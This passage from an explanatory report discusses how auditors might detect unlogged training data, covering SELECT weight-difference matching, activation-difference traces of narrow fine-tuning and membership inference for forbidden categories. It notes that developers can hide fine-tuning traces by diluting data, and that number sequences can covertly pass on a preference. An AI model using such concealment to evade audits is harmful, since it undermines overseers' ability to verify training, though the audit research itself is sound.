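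The test can't find unlogged data older than the last logged date, such as a novel from 2015. The auditor could extend it by finding events that no logged document mentions and asking the model about them. But the auditor would have to search the log very thoroughly, because a passing reference on one logged page could explain a correct answer.

### Matching documents to the change in the weights

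An auditor with the weights from before and after a stretch of training can look for documents that would have moved them in the same direction. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, did this for fine-tuned models. Let u(x) be the direction in which training on document x would push the original weights θ₀, and let θ₁ be the weights after fine-tuning. Their method, SELECT, looks for the set B of documents with the largest total

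Σ u(x) · (θ₁ − θ₀), summed over the documents in B.

The dot product is large when a document's push and the actual change point the same way. SELECT adds one document at a time and takes account of those it has already chosen. Choosing the documents with the highest individual scores works badly because they tend to resemble one another. To save computing power, SELECT uses only the model's last layer and compresses the results.

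Morris and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-2 model to sort news stories into four subjects. They then used SELECT to choose 1,000 Wikipedia passages, none of which had been in the fine-tuning data, and trained a new model on them. The new model sorted 80% of stories correctly, compared with 66% for a model trained on randomly chosen passages and 88% for one trained on the real fine-tuning data. For a Llama model fine-tuned on web pages, training on the chosen documents reduced perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) from 3.3 to 2.3, and training on the real data reduced it to 2.0.

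These results show that SELECT can find an effective substitute for the missing data, which is a different task from finding the data itself. Morris and colleagues also measured how far the chosen texts were in meaning from the real training data. The distance was 1.07 for SELECT's passages, hardly less than the 1.11 for random ones. When the researchers checked the measure by replacing all the chosen texts with real training examples, the distance fell to 0.685.

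SELECT did better when the collection it searched contained some of the real data, and Morris and colleagues suggest that it may be able to locate that data. But the real data made up at least 10% of the collection in that experiment, compared with 0.1% in the screening example above.

The method might still indicate the topic of the unlogged data if an auditor ran it on several collections and compared the substitutes it produced. For the news task, passages chosen from other news stories gave an accuracy of 82%, those from Wikipedia gave 79%, and those from film reviews gave 36% to 55%. An auditor could have ruled out film reviews, but would have had trouble telling whether the unlogged data was news or encyclopaedia text.

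To look for omissions, the auditor would match data against only the part of the weight change that the log doesn't explain. That part is the difference between the reported checkpoint and the one produced by segment retraining. Morris and colleagues didn't test SELECT on such differences, which would be much smaller than the whole change and would include hardware noise.

An auditor can also find clues in the weights without having a collection to search. *Watch the Weights* (2025) separates the change that fine-tuning makes to each part of a model into its main directions, and claims that these represent the main abilities fine-tuning introduced. An auditor could look for inputs that produce unusually strong activity along those directions. Such inputs would point to a behaviour or a topic, but the auditor would still have to work out what text had caused it.

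### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

The clearest evidence that a model can reveal the subject of unknown training data comes from its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) ran the original and fine-tuned versions of a model on 10,000 random web texts. It then averaged the difference between the two versions' activations over the texts, separately for each of the first five tokens.

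The average differences were related to the fine-tuning even though the texts were not. Minder and colleagues interpreted each difference by finding the words it most resembled and by adding it to the model's activations while the model generated text. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, the words included "Culinary", and adding the difference made the model respond to a request for a joke with something like the title of a baking guide.

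They gave these results to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been fine-tuned for. When it could also question each model five times, it identified the broad purpose of 91% of them. Without the activation results, it managed only 39%, even with 50 questions. It gave an accurate and detailed description for only 30% of the models with the activation results and 1% without. An auditor might therefore learn that the missing data concerned baking, but usually not which texts the developer had used.

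A developer could hide these traces by mixing in other data. Adding one unrelated text for every ten on the chosen subject weakened them considerably. With equal amounts of each, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the subject, although the models sometimes learned the false facts less well. Broad fine-tuning of the kind used to make an ordinary chat model left few or no traces. The weekly model trains on 20,000 varied documents at a time, so 500 repair manuals among them would probably leave no readable trace. The method is better suited to finding a separate, unlogged stage of fine-tuning on one subject.

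The topic can also be misleading. One of the 33 models had been fine-tuned only on sequences of numbers, which another model had generated in a way that passed on a preference for cats. The activation differences pointed clearly to cats. Even if the developer had logged these numbers accurately, an auditor might have spent weeks looking for unlogged texts about cats.

### From a topic to a record

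Knowing the topic makes screening far more productive because a larger share of the candidates will be data the developer used. Suppose the evidence suggests repair manuals, and the auditor collects 10,000, of which the weekly model trained on 800. The test with 3% power and a 1% false positive rate would flag 24 of the 800 and 92 of the other 9,200. About one flagged manual in five would be a real omission, compared with one flagged page in 334 when the auditor screened a million.

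For half of the list to be real, a second test would now need power only about four times its false positive rate, instead of 333 times. The auditor would have to measure that rate again on manuals the model didn't train on.

### Material that the auditor may not hold

For some topics, the auditor can't lawfully collect candidates. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (Thaker, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of child sexual abuse images. Law enforcement may have a few samples to test, but the auditor can't use any to train reference models. The same problem can arise with medical records and company secrets.

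Thaker and colleagues simulated this with image classifiers by withholding one category of picture from the auditor. Tests with reference models failed badly. The reference models had never trained on the withheld category, so they gave its label almost no probability, and almost any confidence from the audited model looked like evidence of training. On CIFAR-100, which sorts pictures into 20 broad categories, LiRA's average power was only 1.4% at a 1% false positive rate.

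Quantile regression did better, with a power of 3.8%. The auditor trains a single model to predict, for each record, the score that only 1% of similar non-members would exceed, and counts the record as a member if it scores above that threshold. The auditor trains this model only on permitted material, but some of the features that make one picture score higher than another also apply to the forbidden category. Quantile regression also did better on text, with up to six times the power of a reference-model test on a GPT-2 model that sorted newsgroup messages by subject.

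All of these experiments used classifiers. Reference models might not fail in the same way for a model that predicts the next token, because next-token prediction doesn't use category labels. A power of 3.8% is little better than the 3% in the screening example, so most positives would be false if the developer had used only a few of the candidates. Thaker and colleagues prove that the intended false positive rate also holds for the forbidden category under certain conditions, but an auditor with no samples from that category can't check whether those conditions are met.

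The police could run the finished test on the samples they hold and give the auditor only the results. The test could show that a developer had probably used a known illegal image, but it could not show this for an image the police had never found.
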